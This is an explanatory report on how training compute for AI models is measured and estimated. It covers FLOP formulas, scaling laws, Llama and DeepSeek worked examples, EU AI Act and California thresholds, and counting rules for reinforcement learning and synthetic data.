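# Measuring compute for transformative AI: metrics and research questions for forecasting and governance

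## What is compute, and why is it measured?

Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The word also covers the hardware capacity to do that calculation, so a company can own a great deal of compute in its data centres and use only a little of it on one model. Forecasters measure compute because its growth is one of their main inputs for estimating when AI might transform society. Legislators and regulators measure it because a count of operations lets them set a threshold for which models deserve scrutiny. Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because both groups often use the same figure.

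### Operations, rates and the stages of a model's life

A computer works in small steps such as adding two numbers, multiplying them or checking which is larger. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, consist largely of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers, which a machine stores in something like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. Each such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOPs measure the amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate at which it is done. *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021) compares a number of operations to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. Writers often use "FLOPs" for the quantity and "FLOPS" for the rate, so readers need to check which one an author means.

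Multiplying a rate of computation by a time gives an amount of computation. A machine that runs at one petaflop/s (10^15 operations per second) for the 86,400 seconds of a day completes 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, or one petaflop/s-day. The kilowatt-hour on an electricity bill likewise multiplies a rate by a time. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Suleyman (2026) puts early deep learning models at about 10^14 FLOP and the largest models of 2025 at over 10^26, which is more than a million petaflop/s-days. The 2025 figure is an executive's own estimate (Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind), but only its order of magnitude matters here.

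Where do all these operations go? A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first long phase, the model predicts the next token over and over across a large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the errors smaller. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost. A prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and computing the adjustments takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

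C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.4 petaflop/s-days.

Developers then make the model more useful through post-training. They fine-tune it on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls this stage "enhancement" and says that it typically takes much less compute than pre-training. That described the models of the time, and nothing about the techniques guarantees that it will stay true.

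Inference means running the finished model to produce output. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in a training run, but a popular model gives an enormous number of answers. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by the chip maker Nvidia that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the workload, and an estimate of 90 per cent by Amazon's cloud business. So most AI hardware at any moment is probably not training anything, and a model's training compute is a poor guide to how much hardware its users will occupy.

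### What scaling laws predict

Counting operations is of little use unless the count is connected to what the model can do. The main evidence for a connection comes from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's size, data and training compute to its loss, a measure of average prediction error. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next.

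Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss on text that they had held back from training. Provided that the data sufficed and the model's size suited the budget, the loss followed

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is cut into tokens. The small exponent is the important part. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11 per cent reduction. A hundred times the compute brings it to 0.79 of the starting value. These are modest gains for a lot of money, but they were very regular. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and within wide limits the shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) hardly affected it.

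A common version of the law adds a floor, a level of loss that no amount of compute removes:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^−α

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. In 2022, Hoffmann and others found curves with a different shape from those of 2020, although Sastry and colleagues note that the strong returns to scale remained. Extending a fitted curve far beyond the data therefore assumes that the regime will not change.

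A bigger problem is that loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and few people care about it for its own sake. They want to know whether a model can write working code or help with a dangerous experiment, and scaling laws predict these abilities much less reliably than they predict loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. On other tasks, performance jumps suddenly, gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers.

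Part of this irregularity comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If accuracy per token rises smoothly from 80 to 95 per cent, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Some researchers have concluded that abilities seem to appear suddenly largely because of all-or-nothing scoring. Others reasonably reply that real tasks often require a fully correct answer, and that it is hard to identify in advance a smoother metric that would predict how often models produce one. On the evidence so far, better metrics remove only some of the surprises.

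According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were pre-trained on the same data, even when they differ in size or architecture. But it can be hard to predict which abilities come with a given loss. Different companies also train on different data, so equal compute at two companies is weak evidence of equal ability.

Forecasters most want to date the arrival of transformative AI, which this literature defines as AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on a system's effects, a system could qualify without resembling a human mind, and no test score would establish whether it did. The definition also does not specify how many operations such a system would require, so a forecaster has to estimate that separately, for instance by a comparison with the human brain.

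### Where the subject came from

In May 2018 the AI company OpenAI published *AI and compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that shaped most later work. It covered well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Over that period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, the pace commonly associated with Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

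Amodei and Hernandez tracked the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because they thought it was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. One reason they gave for tracking compute at all is that it is "unusually quantifiable", while improvements in algorithms and data are hard to track.

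Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, quickly pointed out that experiments growing at such a rate would soon become unaffordable. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* raised the more basic objection that OpenAI's data covered only the best-resourced projects. The trend is clearly relevant if progress depends mostly on what the single richest team can do, but it implies little if progress depends on the compute that a typical talented researcher can get. Calculating the trend cannot settle which view is right, because they disagree about what causes progress.

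Lennart Heim's series of 2021 took up the subject again, with more models and more attention to hardware. Its appendix contains Heim's list of research questions, which he introduced as things he was curious about and nothing close to a research agenda. The main ones are these:

- **Price.** How much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and how much from better hardware? Forecasters often assume that growth must stop when spending reaches about 1 per cent of GDP. If hardware accounts for more of the past growth than they think, the trend can last longer.
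- **Hardware.** Which measures say most about a chip's real performance? Which new kinds of computing deserve watching? Can AI help to design better AI chips, so that progress feeds on itself? Can developers split a training run across several data centres?
- **Scaling.** PanGu-α, a Chinese language model, had more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3 but used less than a fifth of the compute. Would further training have improved it?
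- **Data sets.** Which models belong in a trend, and what should one do with models whose whole point is to use little compute?
- **Algorithms.** How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving on newer data and on other benchmarks?
- **Chip industry.** Could limits on manufacturing slow AI down?
- **Governance and safety.** How do public research budgets for compute compare with those of companies? Could someone switch off hardware remotely?

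Heim marked several of these questions as more important, including the split between spending and hardware, the choice of hardware measures and the feedback from AI to chip design. The question about PanGu-α also illustrates why analysts prefer compute to parameter counts. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but did much less learning. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it processed about 50 billion tokens in training, while GPT-3 processed 300 billion or more.

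### Compute as a policy lever

Heim's questions about control were rough notes. By February 2024 he was a lead author of a long paper on the subject, and remote enforcement through hardware had become one of about a dozen mechanisms under discussion. Sastry and colleagues first argue that, other things being equal, the amount of compute behind a system is among the most reliable indicators of its potential impact. They then give four reasons why governments could act on compute.

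Large-scale compute is detectable because it uses so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy one after publication, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. The compute supply chain is concentrated, with a single manufacturer making most of the world's advanced AI chips. Finally, compute is quantifiable, since an official can count chips and look up their specifications, while nobody has a good way to count research talent.

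The last reason, that compute is easy to measure and verify, is convincing for hardware but less so for models. A regulator can count the chips in a building to learn what a developer could train there. That count does not show how many operations went into training a particular model, and the paper acknowledges in a note that methods for measuring this were not yet fully standardised. A law that regulates models by their training compute needs the figure for each model.

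The paper also describes training compute as a rough proxy. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Some specialised models may be dangerous even when trained with little compute. Direct tests of ability could eventually support better-targeted rules.

### One number, two jobs

Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* reading list puts compute governance and compute-based forecasting under separate headings, and the two activities require different things of a metric.

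Rough compute figures are good enough for forecasting. If every figure in a series is double the true value, the doubling time does not change. If only the latest figure is too high by that much, and compute doubles every six months, a forecast based on it is off by about six months, which is negligible next to the other uncertainties about transformative AI. OpenAI therefore aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

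An inconsistent or short data series can ruin a forecast. For the period that OpenAI had studied, Heim's data gave a compute doubling time of 3.6 months, close to OpenAI's original 3.4. Adding 28 later models raised the doubling time to 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021. Over five years, the 3.4-month rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the 6.2-month rate by about 800. The choice of models and years affected the result far more than any counting error did, and Heim warned that his selection process was ambiguous.

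A legal threshold needs a more precise measure of compute than a trend does. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For a model near that line, a factor of two decides whether the developer must report it, and that difference can come from convention alone, such as whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Heim thought that such details hardly mattered for a trend, but recalled that they had mattered in his earlier work on small devices, where an error of a factor of ten was too much.

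The developer also has to know early whether a model will cross the threshold, because the order covered planned training as well as completed models. A developer can multiply parameters by tokens to estimate compute before buying any chip time, whereas test scores are available only once there is a model to test. This is a good reason for a legislator to accept a cruder measure than a forecaster would like. The drawback is that a developer who knows exactly where the threshold is can plan to stay just below it.

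## How is a model's training compute estimated?

An analyst can estimate a model's training compute in two ways. The first is to count the operations that training requires, based on the model's size and how much text it processed. The second is to multiply the speed of the chips the developer used by how long they ran. Both calculations are simple, but choosing the inputs is difficult, and a single mistake can change the estimate by a factor of eighteen.

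### Counting operations from the model's design

In the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Two of the six operations for each parameter and token come from the forward pass, which produces a prediction. Each layer receives a list of numbers that represents the token, and the computer multiplies each of the layer's parameters by one of those numbers and adds the product to a running total.

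In the backward pass, the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would change the error. This takes two calculations per layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that the training procedure can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, and the computer uses that result to work out the adjustments for the layer before it. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so together they account for the other four operations. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the same three multiplications, one forward and two backward.

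A developer who adds image input to a finished language model may freeze some of the old parameters. Training doesn't adjust frozen parameters, but it may still have to carry the error back through them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) therefore counts four operations for a frozen parameter instead of six. Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, to help it apply the EU AI Act.

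D is the number of tokens the model processes, so repeated text counts each time. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which makes D about 10 trillion.

Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, makes a good worked example because Meta published so much about it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

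C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total. Its engineers probably used the same formula, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic and not much else.

### Counting from the hardware

The second formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where N now means the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of the peak that the run achieves. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 per cent. Meta measured 43 per cent with 8,192 chips, 41 per cent with 16,384, and 38 per cent when it trained on very long texts.

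Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and got about 400 trillion operations per second from each, or 6.6 × 10^18 in total. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take 5.8 million seconds, which is 67 days, or about 26 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). The result is plausible, since Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months. But this calculation works backwards from the total that 6ND gave, so it only shows that Meta's figures are consistent with each other. A real test would start from the GPU-hours in Meta's own logs.

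The two methods may still share an error. Engineers usually report "model FLOP utilisation", which they calculate by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token that the model's design implies, then dividing by the hardware's peak rate. The operations per token depend on the parameter count, so using this figure in the hardware formula carries over any mistake in that count. An independent estimate needs a utilisation figure from the chips' activity counters, or at least from comparable runs.

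Estimates can also go wrong on the number of chips. Meta's cluster held about 24,000 H100s, but the Llama training run used at most 16,000 of them, so counting every chip would overestimate the run's compute by about half. The number in use can also change during a run, in which case the European Commission tells developers to calculate compute for each period separately and add up the results. Breakdowns seem to have a small effect. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours reduced the Llama run's utilisation by about 1 per cent.

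If nobody has published the utilisation, the analyst has to assume a value. In one example, the Commission assumes 50 per cent for a model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on H100s, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 41 per cent that Meta achieved, the same hours give 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

### Active and total parameters

The most common serious mistake is to use a model's total parameter count as N in the first formula when each token uses only some of the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all its parameters. Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3, for instance, contain 257 small networks called experts. Each token goes through one expert that handles every token and eight others that a selector picks for it, and skips the remaining 248. By the parameter counts in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*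 (2025), one such layer holds 11.5 billion parameters, of which a token uses about 0.6 billion.

The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The formula should include only the active parameters, because only they are used in the arithmetic. DeepSeek-AI trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so using the total would wrongly place this model above the threshold.

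The hardware formula exposes the mistake at once. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts pre-training at 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same peak rate for this kind of arithmetic. Dividing each answer by those hours gives the rate that each chip would have had to sustain:

| Parameters in the formula | 6ND | Rate needed per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
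|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (active) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.34 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 35% | 17% |
| 671 billion (total) | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 628% | 314% |

No chip runs at three times its peak rate, so the larger figure is impossible.

The smaller estimate is slightly too low. It leaves out the later stages, in which DeepSeek-AI extended the length of text the model can handle and then fine-tuned it. Those stages took another 124,000 GPU-hours, about 5 per cent of the pre-training time. The estimate also leaves out extra parts that the model used during training to predict further tokens ahead, which users can discard when they run it. Both corrections are small compared with the factor of three that separates DeepSeek-V3 from the EU's threshold.

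Researchers generally count only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which is correct. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this when it compares the compute behind open models. The Commission's annex is less clear because it never mentions active parameters. It defines the parameter count in 6ND as the total, which is correct for the dense models that the passage covers. A developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to use the annex's more general rule and multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass.

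### What throws the formulas off

Long texts make 6ND too low. Language models use a mechanism called attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and the work this takes grows with the length of the context, the stretch of text that the model handles at once. The operation counts for Llama 3 in *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, include two terms that are proportional to that length. If a token looks back over half the context on average, these terms add roughly

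context length / (12 × width)

to the cost given by 6ND, where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 4 per cent. With 131,072 tokens it adds 67 per cent. Meta did most of the training at the shorter length. Erben and colleagues put the share of very long texts at about 5 per cent and the detailed total at 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is only 6 or 7 per cent above the simple estimate. So 6ND was good enough for this model, and it would be a poor guide to one that a developer trained mainly on book-length texts.

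According to a footnote in the Commission's annex, 6ND is safe to use if the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the context length. This seems to be a slip, because every model with a billion parameters passes that test at any context length now in use. Llama passes it at 131,072 tokens, where the formula leaves out two fifths of the computation. The test makes sense if the number of parameters is replaced with the model's width.

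Some image models apply the same parameters to one patch of an image after another, so the number of operations also depends on the image's size. Multiplying by the parameter count therefore underestimates the compute.

Recomputation also complicates the estimate. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, but storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, which is a third more work for the same model. The European Commission allows developers to leave recomputation out, but a total from the chips' activity counters will include it unless someone subtracts it. The amount of extra computation varies a lot. Meta used no recomputation at the 8,000-token length, and DeepSeek-AI repeated only a few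 steps that take little compute.

The peak rate H in the hardware formula depends on the number format, which fixes how many bits the machine uses to store each number, commonly 32, 16 or 8 in training. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second, though a multiplication counts as one operation in every format. DeepSeek-AI did most of the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits and kept attention and several other parts in 16 or 32, so no single peak rate describes the run. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours and assumed 40 per cent utilisation would get 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP from the 16-bit peak and 7.6 × 10^24 from the 8-bit peak.

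Training compute is harder to estimate when jobs share a chip. If a developer trains one model on a chip while generating text with another, current tools cannot measure each job's utilisation separately. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the smallest format in use, and accept that this may overstate the total. They expect chip sharing to be rare in the largest training runs because it is hard to fit two jobs into a chip's memory.

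### Does a low-precision operation count for less?

The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The argument is that the threshold is supposed to track what a model can do, which precision seems to affect little. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16 bits. DeepSeek-AI tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each, and found that the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.

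The JRC study's annex uses the same rule, but its main text departs from it for BitNet, a design in which each parameter takes a single bit, so that additions can replace the multiplications. In a footnote, Erben and colleagues compare energy use. A multiplication and an addition in 16 bits use 7.66 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the BitNet equivalent uses 0.20. The ratio is about 38, so they divide six by 38 and suggest C ≈ 0.16 × N × D for such a model.

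This cannot be a count of operations. Even without multiplications, the forward pass needs about one addition per parameter for each token, or 1 × N × D before the backward pass. Energy per operation also depends on the chip's manufacturing process. The figures in the footnote are for a 7-nanometre process, and the same training run would have a smaller total on a more efficient chip. By this logic, 8-bit training should also have a lower total, which the study's own annex rules out.

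For a one-bit model with as many parameters and training tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, using the coefficient of 0.16 would cut the estimate from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.0 × 10^24, or from nearly four times the EU's threshold to a tenth of it. In the same passage, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations that the chips actually perform, which is a better rule and does not produce a coefficient of 0.16.

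It is still unclear whether a one-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one, because the evidence for counting them equally comes from formats with 8 bits or more and may not apply to one-bit operations. Settling this would require measuring how much a model learns per operation in each format, which energy figures don't measure.

### How closely do the two methods agree?

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and their hardware. They included only models whose developers had disclosed the inputs for both formulas. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference is not unusual even when the inputs are disclosed.

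They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator take the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. (The study's annex says harmonic mean, which makes hardly any difference here.) If the estimates are 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.18 × 10^25, and neither estimate is more than about 18 per cent away from it. But if the hardware log is right and 6ND has left out a lot of attention compute, the mean is less accurate than the log alone. It seems more sensible to look for the cause of a large gap by checking the context lengths, recomputation and choice of peak rate discussed on the previous pages.

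The Commission lets developers choose their method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total may be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. The developer could therefore follow the guidelines and still report an estimate below the 10^25 threshold for a model that exceeds it. This can happen with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Conversely, a model with a reported estimate between 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25 may be below the threshold. The annex requires developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty, but it has no rule for a range that includes the threshold.

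Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, it also allows larger overestimates than underestimates. A developer's two estimates might be 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, which differ by the average gap in the JRC comparison. Reporting the lower figure when the higher one is right gives an error of 40 per cent, which breaks the rule, while the reverse gives an error of 29 per cent, which the rule allows. Reporting the higher figure is therefore safer, but it puts the model above the threshold, which brings legal duties.

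### When the developer discloses nothing

Few developers report their training compute, and those with the most advanced models often publish neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens. Outsiders then use the same two formulas and guess the missing inputs. Erben and colleagues report that Epoch AI's researchers examined this practice in 2022 and found that the two methods usually agreed within a factor of two, even when some of the inputs were guesses. This agreement supports the formulas, but both estimates could still be wrong.

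The range of estimates widens quickly when an analyst has less information. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a peak rate of about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Suppose the report is right and the analyst knows nothing else about the run. If training took two to four months at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, the total is between 8 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest value is six times the lowest, and the EU's threshold falls inside the range.

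A rough estimate can be good enough for a stage of training that uses a small share of the total compute. Meta did not publish every figure needed to calculate the compute for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on chosen examples. Erben and colleagues assumed 1,000 tokens per example and 16,000 examples per training step, and took the number of steps, about 9,000, from Meta's paper. They estimated 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of pre-training. If that estimate is too low by a factor of five, the model's total would be only about 4 per cent higher.

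An analyst can also estimate training compute from a model's performance. Scaling laws relate compute to loss, and loss to some extent predicts benchmark scores, so the analyst can roughly estimate compute from those scores. This method requires no confidential information, but it estimates the compute that a typical developer would have needed to reach the same scores. It will therefore overestimate the compute used by a company with unusually good data or training methods.

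For the closed frontier models of 2026, an outside estimate that rests on guesses like these is best read as an order of magnitude. It is too imprecise to distinguish 9 × 10^24 operations from 2 × 10^25, which fall on opposite sides of the AI Act's 10^25 threshold.

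## Which computation counts towards a model's total?

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which operations to include in the total. This mattered little when pre-training took nearly all the compute. Today, a developer may also use compute for reinforcement learning, for training text written by another model (synthetic data), and for a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation). Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also need compute. Some developers start from the weights, or trained parameters, of an earlier model, and all developers run some experiments that fail. The same model can be above or below a legal threshold depending on which of these a rule includes.

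### Four counting rules

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the "cumulative" computation used in training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, with exceptions listed in Annex A.1. The Commission uses a second, narrower definition of training compute for models that do not pose systemic risk, which covers only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates.

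In the JRC study, Erben and colleagues propose three rules of their own:

- R1 includes a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Anything else stays out.
- R2 is their proposal to average the hardware and parameter estimates.
- R3 lets developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

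The other two rules are shorter. *Measuring Training Compute* is guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. *California SB 53* (2025) is a state law on frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Item | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | State of California (SB 53) |
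|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, including the model's own attempts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Synthetic data | Counts if private, with discarded samples | Does not count if reusable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a distillation teacher | Does not count | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | Does not count, unless the two models train each other | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
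| Merged or reused weights | Count | Count, with special rules against double counting | Count if the parts then train together | Original run counts, plus later modifications |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Tolerance | Estimate accurate to within 30% | Under 20% may go without detailed tracking | Approximations under 5% | None stated |

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A larger teacher model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, generates private synthetic data for it using another 1 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 excludes reusable synthetic data, so the total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission includes the data, which raises the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold.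 Adding the teacher's own training would bring it to about 4 × 10^25, but none of the four rules requires that. The natural reading of SB 53 also gives 9.5 × 10^24, although the model is far below California's threshold under all of these counts.

R3 could lower the figure again. Reinforcement learning is 16 per cent of the 9.5 × 10^24, which is within the 20 per cent allowance, so the developer could apparently leave it out of detailed tracking. Erben and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they clearly want reinforcement learning in the total. But the allowance is large for a model this close to the threshold, and it covers a stage of training that has been growing quickly.

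### Reinforcement learning runs

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into three parts: generating the model's attempts at a task, updating the model to make successful attempts more likely, and running the model that scores them. The same total is enough for a larger model with fewer attempts or a smaller one with more, so Wilhelm wants papers to report the split as well as the total.

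Applying 6ND to a reinforcement learning run undercounts its compute, sometimes badly, because the formula omits the compute used to generate and score attempts. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose the scoring model is as large as the model in training. If the developer trains on every attempt, each token takes ten operations per parameter, six of them for updates. If the developer trains on only one attempt in eight, each token that reaches training takes 38, including the generation and scoring of discarded attempts, and the updates are 16 per cent of the total.

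AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, is an extreme case. Its neural network suggested moves, a search procedure refined them by exploring the positions that might follow, and the network then trained on the results. According to Erben and colleagues, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, 540 times the 10^11 FLOP used to train on it. A count of the training steps alone would therefore leave out more than 99 per cent of the computation.

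Erben and colleagues would count all the computation AlphaGo Zero used to produce its training positions, because it produced them for its own current level of play and they would be much less useful to another model. This seems right. The search made the examples better than the network's first guesses, so the program would have learned little without it. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model and the AI Act would not cover it, but language models now learn in similar ways.

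The measured benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the metric. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that it substantially increased the share of problems that models solved on the first attempt, and that more of it kept helping. When models had 16 attempts and needed only one to succeed, the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, improved sharply at first, while larger models hardly improved and sometimes got slightly worse. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly made the larger models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, which is still a real gain for a user who needs a correct answer the first time.

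### How large has the reinforcement learning share become?

In a 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, was an early sign that this was changing. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of its compute went to post-training, and admit that they would not have expected this a year earlier.

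The essay estimates that compute for reasoning training (post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length) had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at one tenth of pre-training compute, it would catch up with pre-training in about four to seven months. This growth cannot last, because once reasoning training takes most of the budget, it can only grow as fast as the budget.

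Evidence on whether reinforcement learning compute had caught up with pre-training compute by 2026 is thin, and the most specific figure is second-hand. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post by Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pre-training the base model. The post's headline extends this to frontier labs in general, but one product is not enough evidence for that. If a company's base model took relatively little compute to pre-train, reinforcement learning can make up more than half of the total without an especially large run.

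Other reports suggest the same but do not measure the share. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, attribute the major capability gains of the preceding months to more compute for reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a product head at the data company Scale AI, who said reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. That is a share of one supplier's projects, and a company that supplies human-written data or training tasks would see little of pre-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says the resources needed for complete frontier post-training now put it in a similar position to pre-training at the start of 2023, when pre-training was moving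 out of reach for most researchers.

Small experiments give some idea of where reinforcement learning's share of compute might settle. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. At small budgets, the model was too weak for reinforcement learning to help as much as the pre-training it displaced. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also finds that the best share rises at first, but then it falls again, and pre-training keeps the largest share throughout. Neither result can be confidently applied to a frontier model, but they suggest that a forecaster should not simply extend the recent rise.

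A company that reports using "half our compute" for reinforcement learning may mean half its chip time or half its operations. The two differ because chips spend more of their time waiting during reinforcement learning, since generating text uses them less efficiently than training does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who split its chip time equally between the two would do a third of its operations in reinforcement learning.

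### Does an operation of reasoning training buy more?

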